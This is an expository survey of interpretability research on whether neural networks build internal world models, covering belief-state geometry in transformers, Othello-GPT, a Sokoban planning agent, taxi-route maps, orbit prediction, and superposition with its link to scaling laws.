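*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example, the Zero-One-Random process. It emits a 0, then a 1, then a random 0 or 1, and repeats. Its hidden states are the three positions in this cycle, called Zero, One and Random here after the token that comes next.

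An observer who joins at an unknown point gives each state a probability of 1/3. If the first token they see is a 1, the process must have been in One or Random. One always emits a 1 and then moves to Random, so the first case has probability 1/3. Random emits a 1 half the time and then moves to Zero, so the second has probability 1/6. The belief state is therefore 2/3 Random and 1/3 Zero.

Suppose the second token is a 0. If the process was in Zero (probability 1/3), it was certain to emit a 0 and is now in One. If it was in Random (probability 2/3), it had an even chance of emitting a 0 and is now in Zero. Each case has probability 1/3, so the belief state is half Zero and half One.

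| Tokens seen | Zero | One | Random | Chance that the next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The last two histories lead to different belief states but the same prediction for the next token. If that token is a 0, the histories become 1, 0, 0, which is always followed by a 1, and 0, 1, 0, which is always followed by a 0. A predictor that had merged the two histories into one state could not predict this following token with certainty.

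A recurrent network carries only its memory from one token to the next, so this is the same aliasing problem that low regret limits in agents. Shai and colleagues cite a proof that an optimally predicting recurrent network must keep all past information relevant to any future token. The proof does not directly apply to transformers, which can access every earlier token. A transformer could leave out the difference between 1, 0 and 0, 1 at first and recover it when the next token arrives.

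### The predicted fractal

The main experiment used a process called Mess3, which also has three hidden states. It stays in the same state 90 per cent of the time, and each state emits its own most likely token 85 per cent of the time. A belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle with one corner for each state. Each token moves the belief towards one corner, which maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself. Sequences of two tokens give nine smaller copies, sequences of three give 27, and the possible beliefs form a fractal.

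Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next token, then ran it on every possible sequence. They fitted a linear map from the 64 activations in the final layer to the three probabilities. The map's estimates reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, or a typical error of roughly 0.02.

With 64 activations to combine, a linear map might produce a pattern that isn't there. The researchers therefore fitted the map on 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest, and the error was similar. When they paired the activations with beliefs from other sequences, the map put every point near the centre of the triangle. The fractal emerged gradually during training, as the network's predictions improved.

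In Mess3, however, every belief gives a different set of next-token probabilities, so a network that tracked only those probabilities would produce the same picture. A second process can distinguish the two explanations because many of its 36 belief states give identical next-token predictions. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1, and repeats. The distances between belief states accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the distances between the corresponding points in the network (R² = 0.95). Distances between next-token predictions accounted for only 31 per cent, so the network kept distinctions that were unnecessary for predicting the next token.

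No single layer contained the whole pattern, so the researchers combined the activations of all the layers. The linear map then had at least 256 input activations for only 36 belief states, enough to place 36 well-separated clusters almost anywhere. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the network distinguishes the belief states than that it arranges them in the predicted shape.

Good performance does not require a linear arrangement either. Shai and colleagues describe a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts this second process perfectly, but whose activations do not represent the belief states linearly. If trained networks do represent them linearly, the reason is what gradient descent tends to find, not the task.

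### How attention approximates the update

Exact updating is sequential, because each new belief depends on the one before. Attention instead handles all earlier tokens in parallel and adds up their contributions. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) works out how this restriction should change the beliefs. Under constrained updating, each token contributes a separate correction, equal to the change in belief it would justify if it were the only token seen.

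One version of Mess3 stays in its current state 70 per cent of the time and emits that state's most likely token 60 per cent of the time. One A raises the probability of A's state from 0.33 to 0.60, a correction of 0.27. Because the state may change between steps, only 55 per cent of the correction still applies at the next step, and 30 per cent at the step after. After two As, adding the corrections to 0.33 gives a probability of 0.75, while the exact answer is 0.73. After a long run of As, the sum approaches 0.93 but the exact answer levels off at 0.82, because an exact update changes the probability less when it is already high.

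In the one-layer transformer that Piotrowski and colleagues trained on this process, attention fell by about the predicted factor of 0.55 for each step back, almost regardless of the tokens. Right after attention, the activations formed a different fractal from the Bayesian one, close to what the sum of corrections predicts. The next stage, which handles each position separately, then transformed this fractal into the Bayesian one. The prediction for the intermediate fractal was most accurate when the favourite token appeared between 20 and 60 per cent of the time.

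The theory also predicts when a network needs more than one attention unit, or head. If the chance of moving to each of the other states is x, the factor is 1 − 3x, which is negative when x is above a third. The corrections then alternate in sign from one step to the next. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a single head should not be able to supply both signs. As expected, networks with one head represented the beliefs incompletely and predicted worse. In networks with two heads, one supplied the positive corrections and the other the negative ones.

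This describes the mechanism in more detail than the final fractal could. The theory of ideal prediction describes the beliefs a network should end up with, but predicting the steps also required knowing the architecture, because a recurrent network could reach the same beliefs by exact updates, one token at a time.

### Several ways to hold the same belief

An ideal predictor can hold the same information in more than one form. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five small processes in parallel and turned each combination of their outputs into one of 432 tokens. Nothing in the tokens showed that there were five processes. A network could hold one joint belief about all five processes, with 242 free numbers, or a separate belief about each, with two numbers per process. Both allow perfect predictions when the processes are independent.

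The trained transformers represented the separate beliefs rather than the larger joint belief. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in their activations, whereas the joint belief would have needed 135. Networks with 480 activations per token also represented the beliefs separately, although they had room for the joint one. The training used no weight decay, so something else in gradient descent or the architecture favoured the compact solution.

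Shai and colleagues then replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes the beliefs about the five processes depend on each other, so tracking them separately loses information. As in the cheese experiment, training first reached a simple, imperfect solution. The networks' internal representations still shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With heavy noise, the representations later expanded and the networks recovered the lost accuracy.

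Recurrent networks showed the same preference less clearly, especially when they were wide. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports belief geometry in two types of recurrent network as well as in transformers. For some processes, all of them used fewer dimensions than a list of probabilities over hidden states would need. (The networks are ordinary; "quantum" refers to the mathematics of these compact descriptions.) The architectures therefore all represent information about the future, but not necessarily as probabilities over the hidden states that the experimenters specified.

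### Agents trained by reward

A model that predicts every next token will eventually need almost every distinction in the belief state, but an agent trained by reward may need far fewer. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained recurrent networks to estimate the value of actions. As training progressed, the networks' memories shared more information with ideal beliefs about the variables that mattered for control, and less with beliefs about the variables that did not.

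Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, used a stricter comparison. They trained one map from the agent's memory to the ideal belief and another in the opposite direction. In one of their tasks, the agent chooses repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown odds, and an ideal agent needs to remember only how often each machine has won and lost. If the agent's memory also records the order of the wins, for example, the first map can succeed but the second must fail.

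Kuo and colleagues found that agents trained only on reward chose almost optimally, but their memories were not equivalent to the ideal belief. Also training agents to predict their next observation and reward brought their memories closer to it. These results are direct evidence that the minimality assumed in Corollary 5 of *What Capable Agents Must Know* does not follow from good performance.

In a harder task, one of ten machines gave a reward of 5 and the others gave 1. An eleventh gave at most 1, but the size of its reward identified the best machine. For example, 0.3 meant the third machine. Only the agents with predictive training learned to use this clue properly. The other agents never performed well enough for a theorem about near-optimal agents to apply to them.

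### Editing the beliefs

Shai and colleagues, in their two studies, and Piotrowski and colleagues read the activations without changing them, so their results do not show that the networks use the beliefs. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tried to steer the Mess3 network from 2024. They shifted its activations along the directions a probe had found, then compared its next-token probabilities with those the new belief would justify.

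| How they found the directions | Error in reading the belief | Error after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | 0.00009 | 0.21 |
| Probe with a penalty on large weights | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Direct search for directions that steer well | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

All errors are mean squared errors. The ordinary probe, the type used in 2024, read the belief best, but steering with it barely affected the output. It relied on directions in which the activations usually vary by only about 0.0001. An ordinary probe can give such a direction an enormous weight if it correlates even slightly with the belief. A tiny shift along that direction then changes the probe's reading completely but leaves the output almost unchanged. A penalty on large weights prevents this. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty strength that steered best, so the second row shows what a penalized probe can do when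 tuned for steering, rather than its default performance. The network does use a representation of the belief, but the most accurate probe identified different directions.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained transformers on pairs of processes that respond to each other's outputs. They then replaced the network's belief about one process with the belief from another sequence. In their main experiment, this moved the prediction about 98 per cent of the way to what an ideal predictor would give after the same change. Partial edits gave intermediate predictions, which a list of stored answers would not explain. The method worked much less well in two set-ups involving one type of process. In the worst case, the edit moved the prediction away from the target, and the researchers do not know why.

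They also found that, in one set-up, linear probes could recover the beliefs from the untrained network with an R² of at least 0.83, compared with at least 0.998 after training. A high probe score alone is therefore weak evidence that training produced what the probe detects.

The sequences in Ehrlich and colleagues' main experiment were eight tokens long, with six possible tokens, which allows about 1.7 million different sequences. Training drew 1.25 billion sequences, so the network could see a typical one hundreds of times. The experiments are therefore a good test of whether gradient descent finds the ideal structure when its data cover all possible sequences, but they don't test what it finds when the data cover only some of them.

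In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open language models not trained specifically on such processes. They gave each model prompts of 20,000 tokens, each drawn from one of 40 small processes, 30 of which they designed for the study. Late in the prompts, linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. In two of the four families of processes, the activations predicted the beliefs better than the true next-token probabilities did.

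These results call for caution, partly because the researchers had picked processes that the models could predict well. Probes also scored surprisingly high on most sequences without any long-range structure, so general features of the activations explain part of the result. The model they studied most closely typically predicted only about as well as a predictor that uses the last three to five tokens. The probes could recover more information about the process than the model's output reflected.

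Balcells and colleagues then edited the beliefs at the last few positions. The models' predictions shifted towards those the new beliefs implied, most reliably when the edits were in the last third of the layers. Random beliefs did not have this effect. But the belief state also determines the next-token probabilities, so an edit might work only by changing those probabilities. When the researchers altered the beliefs without changing the next-token probabilities, probes could detect the change in later layers. Whether the change affected predictions of later tokens remains unresolved.

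The Emneby and Ehrlich experiments leave the same gap, because they edited the activations just before the network converts them into next-token probabilities. A researcher could test this in the Zero-One-Random process by giving a network the tokens 1, 0 and replacing its belief with the one for 0, 1. The next-token prediction should stay at even odds. If the next token is then a 0, a network that uses the stored belief should predict another 0, while one that looks back at the original tokens should predict a 1.

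## Experiments on games, maps and orbits

The belief-state experiments used small artificial processes. Board games, street maps and planetary orbits also have a known true structure, but they allow far more sequences than training can cover. On these tasks, only some of the high-scoring networks had the expected structure.

### Reading and editing an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the moves so far. The network received each move as one of 60 tokens, with no board and no indication of which squares were neighbours.

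After the network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. To check that it had not just memorised the games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that open with the move C5, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. This copy's error rate on unseen games was only 0.02 per cent.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer brought the error down to 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent on the untrained network.

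To test whether Othello-GPT uses the board, researchers changed its activations until the probe reported one square differently, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had an average of 0.12 wrong or missing moves per board, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, which a table of stored games could not explain.

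The linear probes had failed because they were trained to label discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network instead represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. With those labels, a linear probe classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly. Adding one of the probe's directions to the activations changed a disc's represented owner or removed the disc from the represented board, and the predicted moves changed accordingly. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher's labels don't match how the network represents the state.

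### How the network works out the board

A person following a game from a list of moves would update the board after each one. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need one layer per move to do this, and Othello-GPT has eight layers for games of up to 60 moves. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a linear probe can read the board even from a one-layer network.

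Othello-GPT seems to combine many local rules instead. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a neuron, found in earlier work, that flips the opponent's discs in the network's representation after a move that traps them. It responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4, but not to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It does not check whose discs they are, so it makes mistakes that later layers have to correct. Other neurons, mostly in layers 5 and 6, check whether particular lines of discs make a move legal.

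Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often identified the legal moves before the layer where the full board became readable. As the board fills up, more of the remaining squares are legal, so a simpler rule may be enough. Edits to the board changed the predictions even late in the game, so the network was still using it.

The rules also work least well in late positions. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises to about 7 per cent by move 58. Their probes could tell legal moves from three kinds of illegal move, so the activations contain information about the rules as well as the board. They did not test whether the network uses that information.

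Othello-GPT therefore has and uses a model of the present board state, but it updates that model with a patchwork of rules for particular squares. Nobody could have inferred this just from its almost perfect prediction of legal moves.

### Planning in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that learned the puzzle by reinforcement learning, with no built-in model of the game and no built-in search procedure. Its memory has a position for each square of the grid, and it does three rounds of computation before each move.

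The researchers used probes to look for two predictions about every square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which a box will next leave it. Either prediction can also be "never". Each probe read only the 32 activations at the square's position and did far better than a similar probe that read the puzzle itself.

Across the whole grid, these predictions traced connected routes for the agent and the boxes. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. Some routes that would not have worked were replaced by longer ones. When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves before starting, its plans predicted its later actions more accurately.

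To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a long route and a short one, which the agent normally takes. They edited its memory to mark squares on the short route as "never" and to point the agent, or a box, towards the long one. Editing the last layer made the agent walk the long way in 99 per cent of levels, compared with 28 per cent for random edits of similar size. It made the agent push a box the long way in 81 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for random edits. Editing the first layer was less effective for boxes, at 56 per cent compared with 32 per cent for random edits.

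This is strong evidence that the agent acts on an internal plan, and that the plan includes predictions of where the boxes will go. It is less direct evidence about how the agent predicts what a push will do, because the experiment edited the plan, not the rule for moving boxes. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes from examples. The agent's memory is laid out like the grid, which may have made this solution easier to find. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in another type of network and in a version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

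### A street map from taxi routes

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to give directions in Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training example listed the start, the destination and the direction of every turn. Some transformers learned from shortest routes, some from routes that were shortest under varying traffic, and some from random walks.

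Nearly all of the networks' top predictions were legal turns, and 97 per cent of the routes from the shortest-route network were the shortest. But legal moves can be weak evidence of a model. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all are full. The only illegal move is choosing a full column. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

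They therefore designed two stricter tests based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages. The theorem implies that any two different states differ in which sequences of moves can legally follow them, though the difference may appear only after many moves. For a taxi, the state is the current intersection and the destination.

The merging test takes two routes that lead to the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The separating test takes routes to two different states and measures how many of the continuations legal from only one state the network also allows from only that state, and how many of the differences in the network's own output are real. The network counts as allowing a continuation if it gives each of its turns a probability above 1 per cent.

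| Training routes | Location read correctly by a probe | Same state merged | Real differences reproduced | Network's differences that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| Shortest in varying traffic | 92% | 5% | 24% | 37% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 100% | 99% |

Vafa and colleagues also tested detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones. The shortest-route network's share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent when they replaced 1 per cent of turns, and to 8 per cent when they replaced 10 per cent. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 97 per cent of the time with half its turns replaced, and 74 per cent with three quarters replaced.

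Finally, they drew the map implied by each network's routes. Their algorithm used real streets wherever possible and added a new one only when a route included a turn that no real street allowed. Even the random-walk network's map had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets.

The same tests gave different results for two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games merged 98 per cent of move sequences that led to the same board. The version trained on championship games merged almost none, and when the researchers replaced a tenth of its moves with other legal ones, only 5 per cent of its games remained valid. Cao and colleagues take this to show that near-perfect legal moves and board probes can coexist with memorized patterns. But Li and colleagues had found that 5 per cent of the championship network's top predictions were illegal and that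 their best probe misread 9 per cent of squares, so the network was not near perfect by either measure.

Some of the low scores for maps come from the design of the tests. A driver on the shortest route north never turns south, so a network that predicts such routes perfectly should give that turn a probability near zero. The separating test counts this as failing to allow a legal turn. The detour test avoids this problem because it accepts any legal route to the destination.

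The merging test is also very strict, because it samples 30 continuations for each pair of routes and a single mismatch is enough to fail. If the continuations contain 1,000 turns in total and mismatches are independent, a network with one mismatch in every 1,400 turns would fail half the time. The random-walk network's score of 50 per cent could therefore come from rare errors.

Rare errors could also account for much of the network's strange map. The algorithm drew the map from 6,400 routes with about 1.6 million turns, and a fifth of the routes contained an illegal turn. Vafa and colleagues tested this explanation by randomly corrupting the same share of correct routes, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. But a network that loses track of its location may make several illegal turns in a row, and changing one turn in a correct route does not reproduce that pattern.

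*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) found a "highly faithful internal map" of Manhattan inside the random-walk network. Interventions showed that the network uses this map to navigate. The paper argues that a map drawn from a network's outputs cannot show whether the internal map is wrong or whether the network has trouble locating and guiding itself on a good one. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained new networks on the same random walks with a different objective that involves predicting the network's own next internal state. The map implied by their routes was visibly closer to the real one. Neither result applies to the shortest-route networks, which did much worse in the detour test.

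### Orbits without forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts planets' positions has learned Newton's law of gravitation. Under this law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of orbits, and its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999.

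They then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on a planet, reasoning that a network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should learn to do this from a few examples. Its predictions were poor. When they fine-tuned it on the size of the force and searched for a formula to fit its predictions, they got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended on a mass but not on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave the correct law every time.

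The comparison is slightly unfair, because a planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so nobody could work out the mass from the positions alone. But this does not explain why some formulas left out the distance.

In a second experiment, on Othello, Vafa and colleagues gave every board a random yes-or-no label, fine-tuned networks on a small number of examples, and checked whether move sequences that led to the same board got the same answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703, while one without that training scored 0.708. The trained networks tended to give the same answer for different boards with the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one.

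These findings are compatible with the results of editing Othello-GPT. Fine-tuning tests whether a model uses its representation of the board when it is trained on a new task, and the model may learn to rely on an easier feature instead.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated the cause of the failure with orbits. The 2025 network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, whose initial representations did not encode which positions were close together. Even after the network was trained, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the tokens' representations with an R² of only 0.86. It is hard to calculate distances, let alone forces, from such an inaccurate representation of space.

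Liu and colleagues switched to continuous coordinates in a simpler simulation, and added noise to the inputs so that the network learned to correct small errors. They varied how many past positions the network could see. With 100 positions, probes read the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, probes read the force better than the ellipse, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force.

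A network given two past positions can calculate the planet's velocity, but it must still calculate how much gravity will bend the path, which is proportional to the force. With 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse and predict the next position along it, as Kepler did before Newton. Networks given more positions also predicted more accurately, so selecting for accuracy would favour the ellipse over the force law in this simulation. The researchers did not edit the activations, so their result shows only that the forces and ellipses can be decoded from them.

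### Whether the failures count against the theorems

The selection theorems have been proved, so a badly behaved network can't refute them, only show that they don't cover networks like it. A defender of the theorems can reply that this is expected, because the theorems guarantee a model only for agents that succeed at deep goals or under many changes to their environment, and networks that can't cope with a detour do neither.

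This defence works for the shortest-route taxi network. The network completed 8 per cent of its routes when a tenth of its turns were replaced, although a legal route to the destination always existed, so its regret in the theorems' sense was about 0.92. The championship version of Othello-GPT did no better when a tenth of its moves were replaced.

But the defence makes the theorems harder to use. Both networks performed well on games and routes like those in training, and only the tests with detours showed that they did not meet the theorems' conditions. Anyone applying a theorem to a trained network has to run such tests first, and those tests may already reveal most of what the theorem would.

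In the 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues prove that if a network gives positive probability to exactly the legal next moves after every possible sequence, it also allows exactly the legal continuations of any length. Nearly perfect performance again gives no such guarantee, as shown by the program that picks columns at random and is right 99 per cent of the time.

The random-walk taxi network is a better test because it handled most detours. If *World Modeling in Transformers* is right, the network's broad competence also came with a model that it uses. Its internal map would then be better than the one its outputs imply, which fits the possibility raised by Richens and colleagues that an agent could know its environment but plan badly. The detours changed the taxi's turns but not the streets, so they did not test the theorem about changing environments.

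The orbit network did the task it was trained on, and that task did not require an accurate estimate of the force. If the positions are a week apart, gravity moves the Earth about 0.0145 astronomical units (AU, the Earth's distance from the sun) away from where its previous velocity would have taken it. The 2025 network's tokens were 0.0143 AU wide, so the effect of gravity in one step is about the width of one token. A network can score an R² of 0.9999 and still estimate the force poorly. If the planets' coordinates typically differ from their average by 5 AU, that score allows a typical error of 0.05 AU, more than three times the effect of gravity in one step.

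Predicting orbits would be harder after a second heavy body arrived, because the planet would no longer follow a simple ellipse. A network that still predicted well would need something closer to the force law. Even then, the theorems would not guarantee that the network did well in the fine-tuning test, because they limit what a competent agent's choices can imply about its environment and do not cover how quickly the agent learns a new task.

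The successes don't all support the theorems either. The 2025 theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes that every state can be reached from every other, but in Sokoban a box pushed into a corner can never come out. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the Sokoban agent, which still learned to plan through gradient descent.

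## Limited capacity, superposition and compressed solutions

The orbit network could do its task without an accurate force law. A network can also fall short of the ideal solution because it is too small to represent everything that solution uses. It then has to leave some things out or represent more things less precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks small enough that we can work out which option is better.

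### Five features in two dimensions

One of their networks receives five numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. (In a language model, a feature might be that the text is about dogs.) The network must compress the five numbers into two and then reconstruct all five. A feature is either inactive, with a strength of 0, or active, with a random strength between 0 and 1. The loss is the sum of the squared errors, weighted by each feature's importance.

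We can draw the two stored numbers as a point on a sheet of paper, and each feature as an arrow from the centre. An active feature moves the point along its arrow in proportion to the feature's strength, and the movements add up. The network reads a feature back by measuring how far the point lies in the direction of its arrow. A ReLU then turns negative readings into zero.

In two dimensions, only two arrows can be at right angles. When the features are always active, the network represents the two most important ones with arrows at right angles and leaves out the other three. When the features are equally important and each is active only 5 per cent of the time, the best network represents all five with arrows spaced 72° apart, with their tips forming a pentagon. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

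Suppose only one feature is active, with strength 1, and all the arrows have length 1. The network's readings are 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two. The ReLU removes the negative readings, which leaves two false readings of 0.31, called interference, and a total squared error of 0.19. A network that kept only two features would have an error of 0 if the active feature was one of them and 1 if not, for an average of 0.6. The trained network reduces interference further by subtracting a small constant from each reading, and lengthens its arrows to compensate.

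Interference is much worse when several features are active. If two non-neighbouring features both have strength 1, the point lands on the arrow between theirs. The network then reads 0.62 for a feature that is absent and only 0.19 for each of the two that are present. If all five have strength 1, the arrows cancel and the point stays at the centre, as if nothing were active.

Sparsity makes such collisions rare. If each feature is active 5 per cent of the time, 90 per cent of the inputs with any active feature have only one. The pentagon's squared error, averaged over all inputs, is about 0.02 even without the subtracted constant, compared with about 0.05 for keeping two features and dropping three.

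Without the ReLU, the negative readings would also count as errors, and the squared error for a single active feature would be 1.5 instead of 0.19. Elhage and colleagues explain that a purely linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions, however rare the features are.

The pentagon is the best solution, but gradient descent does not always find it. Elhage and colleagues found two-dimensional networks surprisingly hard to train, and had to train each one several times and keep the result with the lowest loss.

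### From dropping features to overlapping them

An even smaller network, with two features and one dimension, shows when the best solution changes. The network can keep one feature and ignore the other, or represent both with arrows pointing in opposite directions along a line. The second option works perfectly when only one feature is active, but the arrows partly or wholly cancel when both are.

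Let p be the chance that each feature is active. When p is small, ignoring a feature adds a loss proportional to p, because the network makes an error whenever that feature is active. Representing the two features as opposite arrows adds a loss proportional to p², because an error requires both to be active at once. Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower loss when p is below a threshold, which is about 0.6 if the features are equally important and about 0.16 if the second is only a tenth as important.

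The best arrangement changes suddenly at these points, and the networks in the experiments also switched abruptly from ignoring the second feature to representing it. A modest change in how often a feature occurs in training can therefore determine whether a small network represents it.

In networks with 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features began to overlap first as features became rarer, followed by the most important ones. Networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions represented features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, with two features per dimension, over a wide range of sparsity. Elhage and colleagues suspect that some of this neat geometry is specific to their toy model.

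### The best solution under a limit

Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, determines the lowest average error that any system can achieve if it stores no more than a certain amount of information. This minimum depends on how often each situation occurs and how serious each mistake is.

Suppose the vacuum cleaner's memory holds a single bit. The machine sees whether the kitchen door is open and whether the rug is damp, and each has an even chance of being true. Later it must bet on one of these facts, the door nine times out of ten and the rug one time out of ten. It would need two bits to win every bet. With one bit, it does best to remember the door and guess about the rug, which loses 5 per cent of its bets. Remembering the rug and guessing about the door would lose 45 per cent. The best one-bit memory therefore merges four situations into two by ignoring the distinction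 that affects fewer bets.

A theorem about perfect agents doesn't apply to the one-bit machine, which can't meet the theorem's assumption, and its conclusion that the machine's memory distinguishes all four situations is false. A theorem about the best one-bit machine could still apply, and would imply that the machine's memory records the door. To use such a theorem, we would have to know how much the machine can store and how often each task occurs, and training would have to find the best solution or something close to it.

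The one-bit machine has an average regret of 0.05, which the aliasing bound in *What Capable Agents Must Know* allows. Low average regret therefore permits an agent to lose distinctions that are rarely needed or make little difference, and limited capacity forces it to lose some of them. No one-bit machine can keep its regret below a half on every bet in every situation, so a theorem that assumed low worst-case regret would still be true but would not apply to any machine of this size.

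Merging is not always the best way to save space. A machine that has to remember 1,000 equally important yes-or-no facts in 500 bits gets 25 per cent wrong if it stores half of them and guesses the rest. Shannon's theory shows that a code in which each bit carries information about many facts can reduce the error rate to about 11 per cent. Superposition helps in a similar way, by spreading small errors over many features instead of dropping some completely.

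Rate-distortion theory does not account for how hard it is to encode and decode information, which matters for a network. With unlimited precision, the toy network's two numbers could hold all five strengths exactly, for example by interleaving their digits. A weighted sum followed by a ReLU cannot decode such a code, so the pentagon is best only among the solutions that work with this simple decoder.

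### Superposition and scaling laws

As language models get bigger, their loss falls in a regular pattern called a scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that superposition is an important cause. They adapted the toy model to have up to 10,240 features, some much more common than others, and measured how the loss changed with the number of dimensions, m.

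Weight decay controlled the amount of superposition in the networks. With strong weight decay, the networks represented only the most common features, and the loss was proportional to the total frequency of the features they dropped. How quickly the loss fell with network size therefore depended on the feature frequencies in the data. For example, if the nth most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/n^1.2, doubling the number of dimensions should reduce the loss by only about 13 per cent.

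When Liu and colleagues instead pushed every arrow towards length 1, the networks represented all the features and the loss roughly halved with each doubling of the number of dimensions, m, unless the frequencies were very uneven. The loss halves because, when many arrows of length 1 are spread evenly through m dimensions, two of them typically overlap by about 1/√m, and the error depends on the square of that overlap, which is about 1/m.

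Networks with more superposition also had a lower loss than others of the same size. Weight decay removed useful but rare features here, even though it had looked like the bias most likely to produce minimal memories.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature. A vocabulary of over 50,000 tokens has to fit into a few thousand dimensions at most, so the tokens' directions must overlap. The average squared overlap was roughly 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. The loss, minus a part that does not depend on size, fell as m to the power −0.91, close to the predicted −1. They estimated a similar exponent, −0.88, for the Chinchilla models.

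This is good evidence that the models store tokens in superposition, but weaker evidence that superposition causes the scaling law. Random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the overlaps do not show that training arranged the tokens well. The toy model also leaves out the models' layers, which contribute to the loss. Liu and colleagues argue that this contribution should shrink at a similar rate if designers balance width and depth well, but they did not measure it separately. They also cite a different toy model, which predicts the same 1/m pattern because parts of the network do the same job and their noise averages out.

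### Storing features and computing with them

The pentagon network stores features and recovers them, but a language model also has to compute with them. Each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a list of numbers called the residual stream. Much of the computation happens in blocks called MLPs, whose hidden units are the neurons in this debate. Neurons compute in superposition when each one serves several unrelated features. A network could store features in superposition in the residual stream without its neurons computing in superposition.

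Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can compute the absolute values of features in superposition. They suggested that real networks may behave like noisy versions of much larger ones in which no features overlap.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects large models to use this kind of compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved. The residual stream also needs compression more than the neurons do. A method that splits a network's parameters into separate components found fewer active components in the MLPs than there were neurons, which supports this view. But this is mostly an argument about efficiency, and gradient descent need not find the most efficient solution.

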